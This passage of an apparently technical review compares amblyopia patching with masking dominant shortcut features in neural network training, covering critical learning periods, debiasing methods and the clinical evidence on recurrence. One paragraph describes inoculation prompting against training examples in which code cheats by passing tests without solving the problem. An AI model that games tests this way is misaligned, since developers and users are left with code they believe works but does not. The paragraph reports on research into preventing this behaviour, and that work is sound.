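At the start of training, this quantity is 1. With 5% exceptions it falls to 0.19, so the model keeps learning the weaker feature at about a fifth of the original speed. Blanking a perfect shortcut in 19% of examples would give an equally strong training signal. With 1% exceptions the quantity is 0.04, and with none it is zero, so the signal has to come from something else, such as covering or a separate loss for the weaker channel.

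Exceptions to the shortcut help only if the model learns something general from them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, trained a network on small photographs in which a type of image corruption was the shortcut. The network learned the shortcut in roughly the first 60 of 500 epochs. It then made fewer errors on the rare training images that broke the pattern, but still did badly on new images of that kind, apparently because it had memorised the exceptions.

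Pretraining can also supply the weaker feature, so the best candidate for covering is a model trained from scratch on data where that feature is hard to learn and the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly.

### Supplying the shortcut instead of hiding it

ETF-Debias, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, does almost the opposite of covering. During training, it gives the network a ready-made version of the shortcut so that the network doesn't have to learn its own. Each image comes with a fixed list of numbers, called a prime, that encodes its shortcut, such as the type of background. The last layer receives both the prime and the features the network computes from the image. At test time, zeros replace the prime, so the network has to rely on the features.

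The primes for different backgrounds are as far apart as possible, which imitates the features of a network that has learned the shortcut perfectly. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on two artificial and three real datasets. But their method needs shortcut labels for every training image, whereas DFR needs them only for a small balanced set. Active shortcut debiasing uses the same idea, with an artificial feature that replaces the unwanted one during training and that the developer can remove afterwards.

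In the two-weight model, if the prime supplies the prediction (1 − 2λ)s, the remaining error has no average correlation with s, so training does not push the network to learn the background from the image. The exceptions still give the weaker feature its push of 4λ(1 − λ). Covering, by contrast, creates new error by removing the shortcut. It therefore still works when the shortcut has no exceptions, whereas a prime would then remove all the error and the network would learn nothing useful.

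Inoculation prompting applies similar logic to language models. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming examples, but some of the solutions cheat by passing the given tests without solving the problem. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this cheating, and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already asks for cheating, training is less likely to make it the model's default behaviour. The model still trains on the bad examples and can still cheat, so a different prompt might bring the behaviour out.

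### What the amblyopic eye can do alone

Doctors measure acuity in the amblyopic eye with the fellow eye covered, which is much like testing a network on birds against a grey background. The networks recovered almost all their accuracy in that test, but amblyopic eyes still see poorly, at 20/100 or worse in children with severe amblyopia. Suppression while both eyes are open therefore cannot be the whole problem, and relearning how to combine the eyes would probably not restore normal acuity. The amblyopic eye's own processing also needs to improve, even if, as Hess could argue, years of suppression caused the loss.

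Recordings from animals show that some of the loss is nevertheless due to suppression. In cats raised with one eye closed, few cells in the visual cortex respond to that eye. When researchers removed the other eye or blocked its signals, more cells responded to the deprived eye, some so soon that new connections probably had no time to grow. The deprived eye must still have had working connections to those cells, but activity from the stronger eye had suppressed their effect.

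The retina keeps sending signals in the dark, so a patch does not silence an eye in this way. The usual acuity test may therefore underestimate how well the amblyopic eye's connections could let it see.

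## Whether covering works only early

Covering the dominant channel would be much less useful if it worked only near the start of learning, because developers often don't discover a shortcut until after they have trained a model. Most research on timing is about how late in learning a bad input can still do lasting harm. Researchers often use "critical period" both for the stage when such harm is possible and for the stage when treatment still works, but the two stages need not end at the same time.

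### Closing one eye

Hubel and Wiesel's main method was to sew one eyelid shut in a young animal and later record from cells in its visual cortex. Many of these cells normally respond to both eyes. After the closure, most respond only to the eye that stayed open, as *Retinal and Optic Nerve Integrity Following Monocular Inactivation* describes. The closed eye's connections to the cortex weaken, and then the cells that relay its signals shrink.

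When one eye is covered early in life, the open eye seems to do much of the damage by taking over cells that the two eyes would otherwise share. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) note in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* that kittens with one eye covered early in life were more affected than kittens with both eyes covered, which disuse alone doesn't explain. *Human deprivation amblyopia* (2023), a review of animal research, adds that the closed eye's connections do not weaken in the same way in the part of the cortex that receives signals from only one eye.

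To test whether the damage is reversible, researchers open the closed eye and sew the other one shut. This is the animal version of patching, and its effect depends heavily on age. In kittens four or five weeks old, three days of reversal noticeably changes which eye the cortical cells respond to. By about seven weeks of age, it does little to undo the effects of a long closure.

### How children's response changes with age

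The time limit is strictest for children born with a cataract in one eye. Before the 1980s their results were so poor that some doctors advised against treatment. The animal experiments prompted doctors to try much earlier surgery, followed by a contact lens and patching. According to *Human deprivation amblyopia*, infants treated before four months of age can do fairly well, though often without reaching normal vision. Those treated later end up with vision ranging from about 20/160 to seeing only a moving hand. Some specialists therefore recommend starting treatment before six weeks. Good results require extensive patching as well as early surgery.

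For the more common kinds of amblyopia, the response to treatment declines more slowly with age. *Vision screening in newborns and early childhood* summarises a pooled analysis of four American trials with 996 children. Those aged 7 to 12 responded less than younger children, especially if their amblyopia was severe. Children aged 3 and 4 did not do significantly better than those aged 5 and 6.

Another study in that summary suggests that older children may need a higher dose. Among children under four, patching for three to six hours a day worked no better than patching for under three. Among those aged four to six, the longer hours worked better. This result is consistent with a treatment window that is starting to close, but also with a brain that only changes more slowly with age.

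Some studies find no effect of age. *Ocular and visual perceptive factors associated with treatment outcomes* followed 92 patients with unequal focus and found that age did not predict success. However, about 90% of the patients were eight or younger, so the study provides little evidence about older children. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* cites a group of 44 patients aged 9 to 55 whose improvement after visual training was unrelated to age. This is better evidence against a fixed age cut-off, though the group included no young children, who might have improved more.

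Adults can also improve when disease impairs the fellow eye, which then acts somewhat like a patch. *Analysis of the improvement in monocular amblyopia visual acuity* examined 74 such adults and found that the amblyopic eye improved most at ages 18 to 35 and least after 60. However, large recoveries seem uncommon. Only about 10% of people who lose the fellow eye after age 11 recover from amblyopia.

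These results suggest that the response to covering declines with age and that the timing of the decline depends on how badly the eye was deprived, but they do not identify a single age at which treatment stops working.

### Silencing the fellow eye

Two different changes in the brain could explain why the adults who lost an eye recovered. The fellow eye may only have been suppressing connections that already worked, in which case the improvement should disappear if that eye starts working again. The improvement should last if the eye's absence instead allows weak connections to grow stronger.

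Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021), in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, tested whether temporarily silencing the fellow eye works later in life. They kept one eye of each mouse closed for three weeks, until the mice were 47 days old, which is past the end of the critical period at about 32 days. When they opened the eye, the visual cortex responded to it only about half as strongly as in normal mice. They then injected the fellow eye with tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison that silences the retina for about two days. The response to the amblyopic eye returned to normal and stayed there for the remaining weeks of the experiment, long after the fellow eye was working again.

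In other mice, Fong and colleagues sewed the fellow eye shut for a week. By the end of the week, the response to the amblyopic eye had improved about as much as after the injection, but the gain faded over the next few weeks. Covering therefore still worked after the critical period, but only briefly. Measuring the response only right after treatment would have made the two methods look equally good.

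The researchers also silenced the fellow eye of four cats for 8 to 10 days, at an age when sewing it shut achieves little. Afterwards, the cortex responded equally to both eyes for many weeks. In the three cats whose brains they examined, the relay cells for the amblyopic eye had returned to normal size. This recovery is impressive for such severe amblyopia, but the evidence comes from few animals and consists mainly of electrical responses. The cats appeared to see well, but the researchers did not measure their acuity.

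Silencing an eye probably has a different effect from covering it because the retina keeps firing randomly behind a closed lid. Fong and colleagues point to evidence that this activity can weaken connections in a young brain, whereas silence largely preserves them. They suggest that the cortex adapts to silence in ways that make weak connections easier to strengthen.

In 2025, members of the same group found that silencing the amblyopic eye for a couple of days also restored the brain's response to it in adult mice, the Picower Institute at MIT reported. This complicates the explanation above, because silencing the weaker eye should not have helped if the benefit came only from removing the fellow eye's competition. Recovery depended on bursts of activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, according to the eye-care news site Eyewire.

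Retinal silencing is a poor model for covering an input to a network, because setting an input to zero removes its contribution to the prediction without setting off bursts elsewhere or making other weights easier to change. The animal results show that an old brain can still repair the weaker channel, but they don't show that removing the stronger channel enables the repair.

Nobody has shown that the treatment works in people. *Human deprivation amblyopia* reports that silencing the retina for up to 10 days left no visible damage in the eyes of cats and monkeys, and proposes testing recovery in amblyopic monkeys next. In March 2026, De Paola, Jones and colleagues still called retinal silencing a potential treatment in *Loss and recovery of neurofilament in the cat lateral geniculate nucleus*, and noted that researchers know little about its effects on neurons in the visual pathway.

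### Whether a short early treatment does harm

Starting early might not help if the treatment is too short. In several trials, children who had never been treated improved more than those whose earlier treatment had failed. A simpler explanation is that children with hard-to-treat amblyopia are more likely to need a second treatment, but the first treatment might have made the brain less able to respond to another.

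An experiment with kittens can separate these explanations because the researchers decide which animals receive the early treatment. Mitchell (2026) reports such an experiment with 15 kittens in *The influence of prior brief occlusion therapy*. Each kitten had one eye closed for about a week from around three weeks of age. Seven later had the other eye closed for two or three weeks, starting at five or six weeks of age. Six others received the same treatment, but also had that other eye closed for three days beforehand, soon after the first eye was reopened.

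The extra three days seemed to worsen vision in the deprived eye. At three to four months of age, kittens treated once could make out stripes as fine as 2.57 cycles per degree with that eye, on average, while those treated twice could make out only 1.44 (p = 0.01). Comparing siblings makes the result more convincing, because in all four litters that included both kinds of treatment, every kitten treated twice ended up with worse vision in the deprived eye than every sibling treated once.

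The experiment leaves two important doubts. The kittens treated once spent those three days with both eyes open, so they may have benefited from the extra normal vision. Other experiments have shown that even two hours a day of normal vision with both eyes can protect a kitten's acuity from much longer periods with one eye covered. The longer treatment also achieved little by itself, since the kittens treated once did only slightly better than two untreated kittens, which reached 1.60 and 2.66.

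Mitchell concludes that patching should start early, follow an exact schedule and continue for long enough. The result supports caution about interrupting treatment, but it is too small to show that a brief trial of patching harms children.

### Blurring a network's early training

Brains lose flexibility partly because of chemical changes as they age. Artificial networks have no such changes, but *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found that they often fail to recover from a bad start even when their data improve.

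In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, but at first they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging it again. They then removed the blur and trained for another 160 epochs, the same amount of clear training an unimpaired network received. If the blur had lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the unimpaired one. In the worst cases, it made three times as many errors.

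To find out when the network was most vulnerable to blur, Achille and colleagues trained it on clear images except for 40 epochs of blurred ones, which began at a different point in each run. The blur did the most lasting harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Once accuracy had levelled off, the same blur did little or no harm.

The damage doesn't seem to come only from the falling learning rate. The rate fell by 3% each epoch, to about a twentieth of its original value after 100 epochs, which may have left the network little chance to recover. But the researchers found similar damage with a constant learning rate, as well as with a different optimiser and other kinds of network. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

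How well networks recovered also depended on the kind of disturbance. They recovered fully after training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns to ignore fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing false about what images contain.

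The researchers looked for the cause by measuring Fisher information, which is how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. Fisher information rose during the early phase, when the network was most vulnerable, and then fell. After a long period of blur, the network relied mostly on its later layers, which handle the overall content of an image, and still did after the images became clear. If the blur ended sooner, the network could still come to rely more on its middle layers.

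These networks had only one input, so the blur resembles a cataract in both eyes. The experiment shows that a network can fail to recover from poor early data, but there was no stronger input to cover.

### A network with two eyes

Kleinman and colleagues extended the experiment to a network with two pathways. They split each CIFAR-10 image down the middle and sent the left half to one pathway and the right half to the other. The network added the two results and processed the sum in shared layers. Neither half was more informative on average, so any lasting imbalance had to come from what the researchers did to the inputs.

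They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then made both halves clear and trained for another 180 epochs. To measure how much the network used each half, they looked at the units just before its final layer. For each unit, they held one half of the image fixed, swapped in many versions of the other half, and recorded how much the unit's output varied. The relative source variance combines the two measurements:

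RSV = (V_R − V_L) / (V_R + V_L)

V_R is the variance when only the right half changes, and V_L is the variance when only the left half changes. A unit that responds equally to both halves scores 0. If the left half causes three times as much variance as the right, the score is −0.5. A unit that ignores the right half scores −1.

Without blur, most units scored near 0. After a long enough blur, nearly all scored close to −1, even though the network had since trained for 180 epochs on images with a clear right half. Accuracy fell much less than one might expect from this imbalance, because half an image is often enough to recognise an object. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss most of the problem.

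In one version, Kleinman and colleagues also blanked each half in a random 10% of training examples to measure how much information the network had about each half. This mild form of modality dropout did not prevent the imbalance. After a long blur, the network could extract almost nothing useful from the right half alone. But the left half was missing for the equivalent of at most 18 of the 180 clear epochs, so heavier blanking might have worked better.

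This problem is worse than the one in the Waterbirds experiments, where the network still had good bird features even though it relied on the background. Changing only the last layer would not help much here, because the units that feed into it hardly respond to the right half.

The researchers also simulated misaligned eyes. For the first part of training, they kept both halves clear but took them from different images. The units split into two groups, each responding to one half, and stayed that way after the halves matched again.

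The training objective can prevent this kind of lasting damage. Kleinman and colleagues trained a network to identify actions from two frames of the same video clip. Pairing frames from unrelated clips early in training lowered the final accuracy by up to 20%. But the same mismatch did almost no lasting harm when the network first learned to fill in covered patches of the frames and only later learned to identify actions. This method covered 75% of the patches throughout the first stage. Kleinman and colleagues think it worked because it also rewarded the network for using one frame to reconstruct the other, but they did not test the covering separately.

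### Why an early lead lasts

Kleinman and colleagues later simplified the problem by studying deep linear networks. Each layer in these networks only multiplies and adds, so the researchers could write equations for how the networks learn.

Suppose pathways A and B can both supply the same feature, and the correct answer requires a total contribution of S. Their current contributions are K_A and K_B, and each pathway has D layers. If all the layers in a pathway start with equally small weights, the equation for B simplifies to

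growth rate of K_B = D × K_B^(2 − 2/D) × (S − K_A − K_B)

and the equation for A has the same form. The last factor is the shared remaining error, as in the two-weight model, so the pathways are in a race to reduce it.

Depth matters because of the middle factor. With one layer, its exponent is zero, so both pathways grow at the same speed and a small lead stays small. With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its current size, so a pathway that starts twice as large stays twice as large. With more than two, the larger pathway also grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio between them increases. The table shows the outcome when A starts at 2% of the target and B at 1%.

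| Layers in each pathway | A's final share (%) | B's final share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 |
| 3 | 88 | 12 |
| 4 | 94 | 6 |

A short deficit in B gives A this kind of lead. Kleinman and colleagues simulated networks with 2 to 13 layers and stopped B from learning for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs. A ended up supplying more of the feature, and its advantage was larger in deeper networks.

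Each feature also has its own window. A network first learns the features that explain most of the data. Stopping B's learning partway through training left the pathways sharing the features they had already learned, but A took over all the remaining ones. This suggests that the best time to cover a dominant channel depends on when the network would normally learn the feature that needs protection, not just on how long it has been training.

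#### What the late deficits mean for treatment

When Kleinman and colleagues stopped B's learning late in training, almost nothing changed. This suggests that a balanced network is safe from later disruption, but an unbalanced network might be just as hard to change, which would make treatment difficult.

The experiment gives little support to the pessimistic reading. The researchers froze B's weights but kept adding its output to the prediction instead of removing it, so A had to learn only what B did not already supply. By late training, the remaining error was close to zero, so both pathways had little left to learn and freezing one could hardly have made a difference.

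Covering A late in training would remove A's contribution, so the remaining error in the equation for B would rise from about zero to S − K_B. B would then learn as if A had never existed. If B had barely grown, this would take about as long as learning the feature from scratch, but the equation allows it. The deep linear model therefore explains why the weaker pathway stays weak, but it doesn't predict that late covering must fail.

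One of Kleinman and colleagues' simulations supports this. They stopped B from learning for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one feature. When B could learn again, it learned only that feature. They modelled this on a 1972 experiment by Ray Guillery, who closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged eye could no longer see. In both cases the weaker channel recovered where it had no competition, but the obstruction to the stronger channel was permanent and began early.

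In the earlier work with split images, Kleinman and colleagues argue that nonlinear networks can get stuck in a poor arrangement that a linear network would eventually leave. Covering the left half might therefore restart learning in the right half without producing features as good as those of a network that had used both halves from the beginning.

The amount of data also matters. In another part of the deep linear study, the network first trained on one table, then had to fill in the missing entries of a simpler one with 10,000 cells. Long training on the first table permanently worsened performance on the second when 2,000 entries were known, but with 4,000 the network recovered completely, however long the first training had lasted. With few known entries, many solutions fit the data, and the network settled on one close to what it had already learned. Late covering may therefore work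 better when the data rule out more of the solutions close to the old one.

### When to start covering a model's input

None of these network studies covered the stronger pathway as a treatment. They show that an early disadvantage can last through a long period of normal training, which is like giving a child glasses but no patch. The random blanking in the split-image network came closest to this treatment, but it was light and affected both pathways equally.

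MaskTune gives more direct evidence that covering can work late, since it masks the dominant feature only after ordinary training. But the weaker feature had probably partly formed by then. In the split-image network, the right half had almost no influence left by the end of training, so the network would have had to rebuild much more during a late treatment.

Some newer methods are based on the assumption that the early stage of training matters most. InfoReg, a balancing method published in 2025, slows the modality that is learning fastest, but only during an early "prime learning window" when the network takes in information quickly. It reportedly outperforms earlier balancing methods. That result fits the critical-period experiments, but it does not show that slowing the modality later would fail. InfoReg also leaves both inputs visible, so it tests rebalancing rather than covering.

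Progressive modality dropout changes how often an input is blanked during training. A developer can start with heavy blanking and reduce it, much as FACTR reduces its blur, or start with little and increase it. Heavy early blanking gives the model a chance to learn features from the weaker input before it comes to rely on the stronger one. Delaying heavy blanking lets the developer see which input has become dominant before choosing which to blank.

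If some blanking continues, the weights in the two-weight model eventually depend only on the final blanking rate, not on earlier ones. A schedule can have a lasting effect only if early training changes which features the network can learn later, as it did in the deeper networks. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for a deep network trained from scratch and weaker for a pretrained model that already has useful features in both channels.

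## What happens to vision after patching stops

Most children who do well with patching keep most of their gains for at least a year after they stop. The main evidence on those who don't comes from a PEDIG study, *Risk of amblyopia recurrence after cessation of treatment* (2004).

PEDIG enrolled 156 children under eight who were stopping patching or atropine after it had improved their vision by at least three lines, and followed them for 52 weeks without treatment. A recurrence was a loss of two or more lines since the end of treatment, confirmed by a second examination. An unconfirmed loss of that size also counted if the doctor restarted treatment because of it.

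Of the 145 children who completed the study, 35 (24%) had a recurrence. The rate was 25% after patching and 21% after atropine, so gains from covering the fellow eye seem to last about as well as gains from blurring it. Some improvement could remain after a recurrence. For example, a child who had gained three lines and lost two still saw one line better than before treatment.

### Stopping abruptly or tapering

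Among children who had been patching for six to eight hours a day, amblyopia recurred in 11 of the 26 (42%) who stopped abruptly, compared with 3 of the 22 (14%) who first cut down to two hours a day.

However, PEDIG did not assign children to taper at random. Families who tapered may, for example, also have been more careful about glasses and check-ups. The numbers were also small. The odds of recurrence were 4.4 times as high after an abrupt stop, but the margin of error ran from 1.0 (no difference) to 18.7.

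The study would also have missed vision lost during the taper, because children entered it only when they stopped patching completely. If a child's vision slipped before then, the doctor would probably have increased the hours again, and the child would not have joined the study then. Smaller losses wouldn't count either, because the study measured losses from the day treatment ended. Tapering could therefore look protective even if it only moved some losses to before the study began.

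PEDIG called for a randomised trial, and a small one later enrolled 20 patients who were patching for nearly all their waking hours. One group stopped at once, while the other tapered over eight weeks, from about 12 hours a day to 6, then 3, then none. Within a year, amblyopia recurred in 4 of the 17 patients who completed the trial, two in each group.

This is very weak evidence that tapering fails, because each group had only eight or nine patients. At PEDIG's rates, we would expect about four recurrences after an abrupt stop and one after a taper, but two in each group could easily occur by chance.

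A hospital in Newcastle introduced a two-week taper for children who patched for more than three hours a day. Blyth and Bryant (2023), in *Amblyopia Treatment Outcomes Re-Audit*, found that 60% of patients finished with an acuity of 0.25 logMAR or better after the change, compared with 59% before. But they did not count recurrences, so the taper might have reduced them without changing final acuity. The *Brazilian best practice guidelines for amblyopia diagnosis and management* recommend a longer taper, of at least five weeks. This is reasonable because tapering adds little burden, but nobody has shown that it works.

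### Which children lose their gains

Holmes, Melia and colleagues (2007), in *Factors associated with recurrence of amblyopia on cessation of patching*, looked for risk factors in 69 of the children PEDIG had followed. The children whose treatment had been most successful were at the highest risk of recurrence. Each extra line gained during treatment raised the risk by about 50%, and each line of worse acuity at the end lowered it by about a third. A child who had already had one recurrence was 2.7 times as likely to have another.

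Measurement probably explains part of this. A child who has gained six lines has more to lose than one who has gained three. Eye chart scores also vary from day to day, so a child whose score was high by chance when patching stopped will seem to get worse even if nothing has changed. Confirming the later loss with a second examination does not correct for that earlier high score.

*Factors predicting recurrence in successfully treated cases of anisometropic amblyopia* found the same pattern in 102 patients with unequal focus. Amblyopia recurred in thirteen of them within a year, and the risk was higher for those who had improved more or finished treatment with better acuity. Average acuity across the group worsened by only a fifth of a line.

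Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Factors predicting regression of visual acuity following successful treatment of anisometropic amblyopia*, found the opposite in 160 children in southern China. Children with larger gains had a lower risk of recurrence. The conflict probably comes from how they defined recurrence. They counted treatment as successful if the eyes were within two lines of each other, the amblyopic eye had gained three lines, or it had reached 20/25. They counted a recurrence when a child no longer met any of these criteria. A child who had gained five lines could therefore lose two and still pass, while a child who had only just met one criterion could fail after losing a letter or two.

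Having eyes that work well together did not seem to protect vision after patching stopped. Holmes and colleagues found no protective effect of straight eyes or excellent depth perception, and the study of 102 patients found no link with depth perception either. If amblyopia starts when the eyes stop working together, as Hess argues, children whose eyes work well together should be safer. These results count against his view but don't refute it, because the samples were small and a test of depth perception does not directly measure suppression.

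The evidence on how age affects recurrence is mixed. Rahul Bhola and colleagues at the University of Iowa reviewed 653 courses of patching in 449 children. Amblyopia recurred after 27% of the courses, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Amblyopia recurrence after occlusion therapy studied*. The rate fell with age, from about 50% when patching ended or decreased in the first year of life to about 11% when this happened at age 10.

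In *Stability of visual acuity improvement following discontinuation of amblyopia treatment in children*, Hertle, Scheiman and colleagues likewise found that only 7% of 80 children aged 7 to 12 lost two lines or more in the year after treatment, and 82% were still at least two lines better than before treatment. These children wore their glasses throughout. But they could join the study after gaining only two lines, compared with three in the study of younger children, so some had less to lose.

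By contrast, Jia and colleagues and the study of 102 patients found a higher risk in children who started treatment later. The difference between age at starting and age at stopping only partly resolves the conflict, because children who start late also tend to stop late. A younger brain may be more easily changed by whatever caused the amblyopia, and an older child may respond less fully to treatment.

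### Vision at ages 10 and 15

The longest follow-up of a randomised trial is that of PEDIG's *A randomized trial of atropine vs patching for treatment of moderate amblyopia*, which treated children under seven. Two years after the trial began, PEDIG enrolled 188 of the 419 children in a long-term study. At age 10, the amblyopic eyes of the 169 children it could test averaged about 20/32.

In *Atropine vs patching for treatment of moderate amblyopia*, Repka, Kraker and colleagues retested 147 of the group at age 15. Average acuity was about 20/25, and the gap between the eyes was 2.1 lines, almost the same as the 2.0 at age 10. Whether the children had first been assigned atropine or patching made no difference. Those who had entered the trial before age five saw about one line better than those who had entered at five or six.

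This is encouraging, but it does not show that one course of treatment lasts ten years. After the first six months, doctors could treat the children as they saw fit, and 89% had further treatment. Only 6% had any treatment besides glasses between the ages of 10 and 15, so their stable vision in those years is better evidence that the gains can last without more patching. At 15, however, 48% still had a gap of at least two lines, enough for a diagnosis of amblyopia.

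An older study, *Factors affecting long-term results of successfully treated amblyopia* (1992), found less stability. Acuity had deteriorated in 55% of the 104 patients tested an average of 6.4 years after successful patching. An average that stays level, as PEDIG's did, can hide losses in some children if others improve enough to offset them.

### Why published rates run from 6% to 75%

Erica Oltra, in an article for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, gives the range of published recurrence rates as 6% to 75%. Much of that spread can come from what researchers count as a recurrence. Christine De Weger and colleagues followed 282 patients for a median of 3.9 years after treatment, as Healio's *Continued monitoring after amblyopia treatment advised* (2011) describes. Their results would support several very different rates:

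- 27% of the patients lost at least one row on the clinic's eye chart.
- 13% eventually lost two rows.
- 2% lost two logMAR lines, which was the researchers' definition of recurrence. (The rows on the clinic's chart were not equal steps, so two rows could be less than two logMAR lines.)
- 9% would have had a recurrence if the 19 patients who left the study after their first loss had all gone on to lose two logMAR lines.

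The 2% figure is also low because De Weger's clinic usually restarted treatment after a loss of one row, before most patients could lose more.

Short follow-up can also understate how often amblyopia recurs. CureSight is a dichoptic treatment that tracks the child's gaze and blurs the centre of the fellow eye's image while the child watches videos. In its follow-up study, the recurrence rate was 5.3% after 12 weeks and 20.4% after a year, according to Healio's *Visual acuity, stereoacuity maintained 1 year after treatment with CureSight for amblyopia* (2024).

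Most studies follow only children whose treatment succeeded, and they define success differently. The CureSight study reported that children still had an average gain of 2.0 lines after a year, down from 2.7 at 12 weeks. But a 2024 review by the American Academy of Ophthalmology notes that this average leaves out seven children whose amblyopia recurred. The researchers saw only 27 of the original 43 children at one year.

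In *The Need for a Unified Protocol for Termination of Amblyopia Treatment*, Nassar and Mitchell (2018) found no recurrences among 39 children. They had excluded children who missed appointments or did not follow the treatment, and none of the 39 had both strabismus and unequal focus. Follow-up after treatment averaged only ten months and was as short as two months for some.

For a successfully treated young child, PEDIG's recurrence rate of about a quarter in the first year after treatment stops is still the most useful estimate. It comes from a planned follow-up with a strict definition of recurrence, and the Iowa rate is similar.

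### Restarting treatment

When acuity falls, doctors usually start patching again. In De Weger's study, 77 patients lost at least one row, all within two years of stopping, and then had a median of seven more months of treatment. The 39 who followed the treatment moderately or well regained everything they had lost. The other 38 followed it poorly and ended up two rows worse.

This suggests lost acuity is often recoverable, but it probably exaggerates how much recovery depends on effort. De Weger relied on parents' reports of patching and glasses wear, which an orthoptist (a specialist in eye alignment and amblyopia) graded. Parents may also have been less willing to continue when the treatment was not working.

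### Whether dichoptic gains last longer

If amblyopia recurs because suppression remains, the gains from dichoptic treatment should last longer than those from patching. Registry results presented in March 2026 seem to support this. Optometric Management reports that Brenda Bohnsack and colleagues followed 60 children who had finished using the Luminopia headset. After an average of 6.2 months without treatment, two children (3.3%) had lost two lines or more.

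Luminopia, the company that makes the headset, has a large role in this evidence. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Data Registry of Amblyopia Patients on Luminopia Treatment* lists it as the registry's sponsor and the funding source as industry. One author of the recurrence study is S. Hancock, and *Real-world effectiveness of a binocular, dual-mechanism therapy in severe amblyopia* (Kraus, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same registry, lists Shelley Hancock as a Luminopia employee. The company's announcement, covered in Eyewire's *Luminopia research highlights durable vision gains in children with amblyopia*, contrasts the 3% with rates of 20% to 25% after patching.

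That comparison is biased against patching. PEDIG measured its rate over a full year and only in children who had gained at least three lines. The children in the registry had gained 1.4 lines on average by the end of treatment, and a child who has gained one line is unlikely to lose two. With only 60 children, the true rate could also plausibly be as high as 11%.

Recurrence is most common in the first few months, so the registry's six-month follow-up should catch many of the cases. However, CureSight's recurrence rate was similarly low at 12 weeks but rose to about 20% by one year. There is no good evidence yet that dichoptic gains last longer than gains from patching. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign children to the two treatments and follow both groups for at least a year after treatment ends.

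### What brings amblyopia back

Patching improves vision in the amblyopic eye, but it does not straighten a turned eye or correct unequal focus. If the original cause remains when patching stops, it can lead the brain to neglect that eye's input again.

All six patients with a recurrence in De Weger's study had stopped wearing their glasses or had never worn them, despite being very farsighted with astigmatism (uneven focusing within the eye). The difference in focus between the two eyes can also increase as a child grows, because the fellow eye may lose its farsightedness while the amblyopic eye keeps it. De Weger found a higher risk of recurrence when this happened.

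She also found a higher risk in children whose eye turned slightly inward, by four degrees or less, when treatment began. Having both strabismus and unequal focus, the two main causes of amblyopia, seems to be worse than having one. In a group of 182 children, those with both lost an average of 1.1 lines in the year after patching, compared with 0.2 for unequal focus alone and 0.5 for strabismus alone.

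Scaramuzzi and colleagues saw amblyopia recur in 17% of their patients overall, but in half of those with fusion maldevelopment nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement that develops when the eyes fail to work together early in life. This fits the idea that amblyopia returns when a cause remains. Holmes and colleagues' finding that straight eyes gave no protection fits less well. Straight eyes may not be enough if suppression remains, as it did in the patched children Chen and colleagues studied.

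Adults who develop disease in the fellow eye show more directly what happens when a strong competitor returns. In *Analysis of the improvement in monocular amblyopia visual acuity*, the amblyopic eye got worse again in 20 of 74 such patients after doctors treated the fellow eye. This happened more often when the fellow eye had been impaired for less than a year, which suggests that longer relief from competition produces more lasting gains. But a loss of two letters counted as worsening, and eye-chart scores can vary by that much between visits. The rate is also hard to interpret because probably fewer than 74 patients regained good vision in the fellow eye. Some had conditions such as macular degeneration, which doctors often cannot reverse.

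De Weger tells her patients to keep covering the fellow eye occasionally after treatment ends, so that they continue to use the amblyopic eye. If that works, some children may need a small amount of covering for years, even though it no longer improves their vision.

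## What happens in a model when the covered input returns

After a child stops patching, the brain keeps learning from both eyes, and about a quarter of the successfully treated children in PEDIG's study had a recurrence within a year. A model may not keep learning, because developers usually fix its weights before people start using it. The effect of uncovering an input therefore depends on whether training has stopped.

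### Frozen weights and continued training

In a frozen test, the developer fixes the weights after training and then gives the model both inputs. This shows how much the dominant input influences the model at the end of training, especially if that input now points to the wrong answer. The model cannot relapse, because fixed weights give the same response to the same input however long people use the model.

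In a continued-training test, the dominant input returns while the weights are still changing. The model may then show a return of reliance, drifting back to the dominant channel. Only this test resembles the recurrence of amblyopia. The test matters in practice because developers often fine-tune a finished model on new data in which the old shortcut still predicts the answer.

Most of the methods described so far have faced only the frozen test, if that.

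| Method | Input returns, weights frozen | Input returns, training continues |
|---|---|---|
| ModDrop | No loss of accuracy; slightly better when motion capture was noisy | Not tested |
| MaskTune | Passed with a reversed shortcut | Failed when later rounds uncovered an earlier shortcut |
| Lens | Not tested, as the test images had no shortcuts | Training cycled, and reliance could return |
| FACTR | Better with new objects | Barely tested, as the blur lasted until the final step |
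| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Better on the worst groups in four datasets | Not tested |

### A worked example

The two-weight model shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose both channels carry the correct answer y perfectly, with the illustrative values x_s = 3y and x_w = y. If both weights start at zero, w_s grows three times as fast as w_w, and the error disappears when they reach 0.3 and 0.1. The strong channel then contributes 0.9y and the weaker one 0.1y.

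Covering x_s means setting it to zero. Its weight then stops changing, because the size of each update depends on the signal. The weaker channel has to supply the whole answer, so w_w rises to 1.

When x_s returns, the prediction is 0.9y + y = 1.9y, almost twice the correct answer. If training continues, it corrects this overshoot. w_s again changes three times as fast as w_w, but this time both weights fall. w_s settles at 0.03 and w_w at 0.91.

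| Stage | w_s | w_w | Strong channel's contribution | Weaker channel's contribution | Prediction if x_s becomes −3y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9y | 0.1y | −0.8y |
| After covering | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9y | y | 0.1y |
| After more training on both | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.09y | 0.91y | 0.82y |

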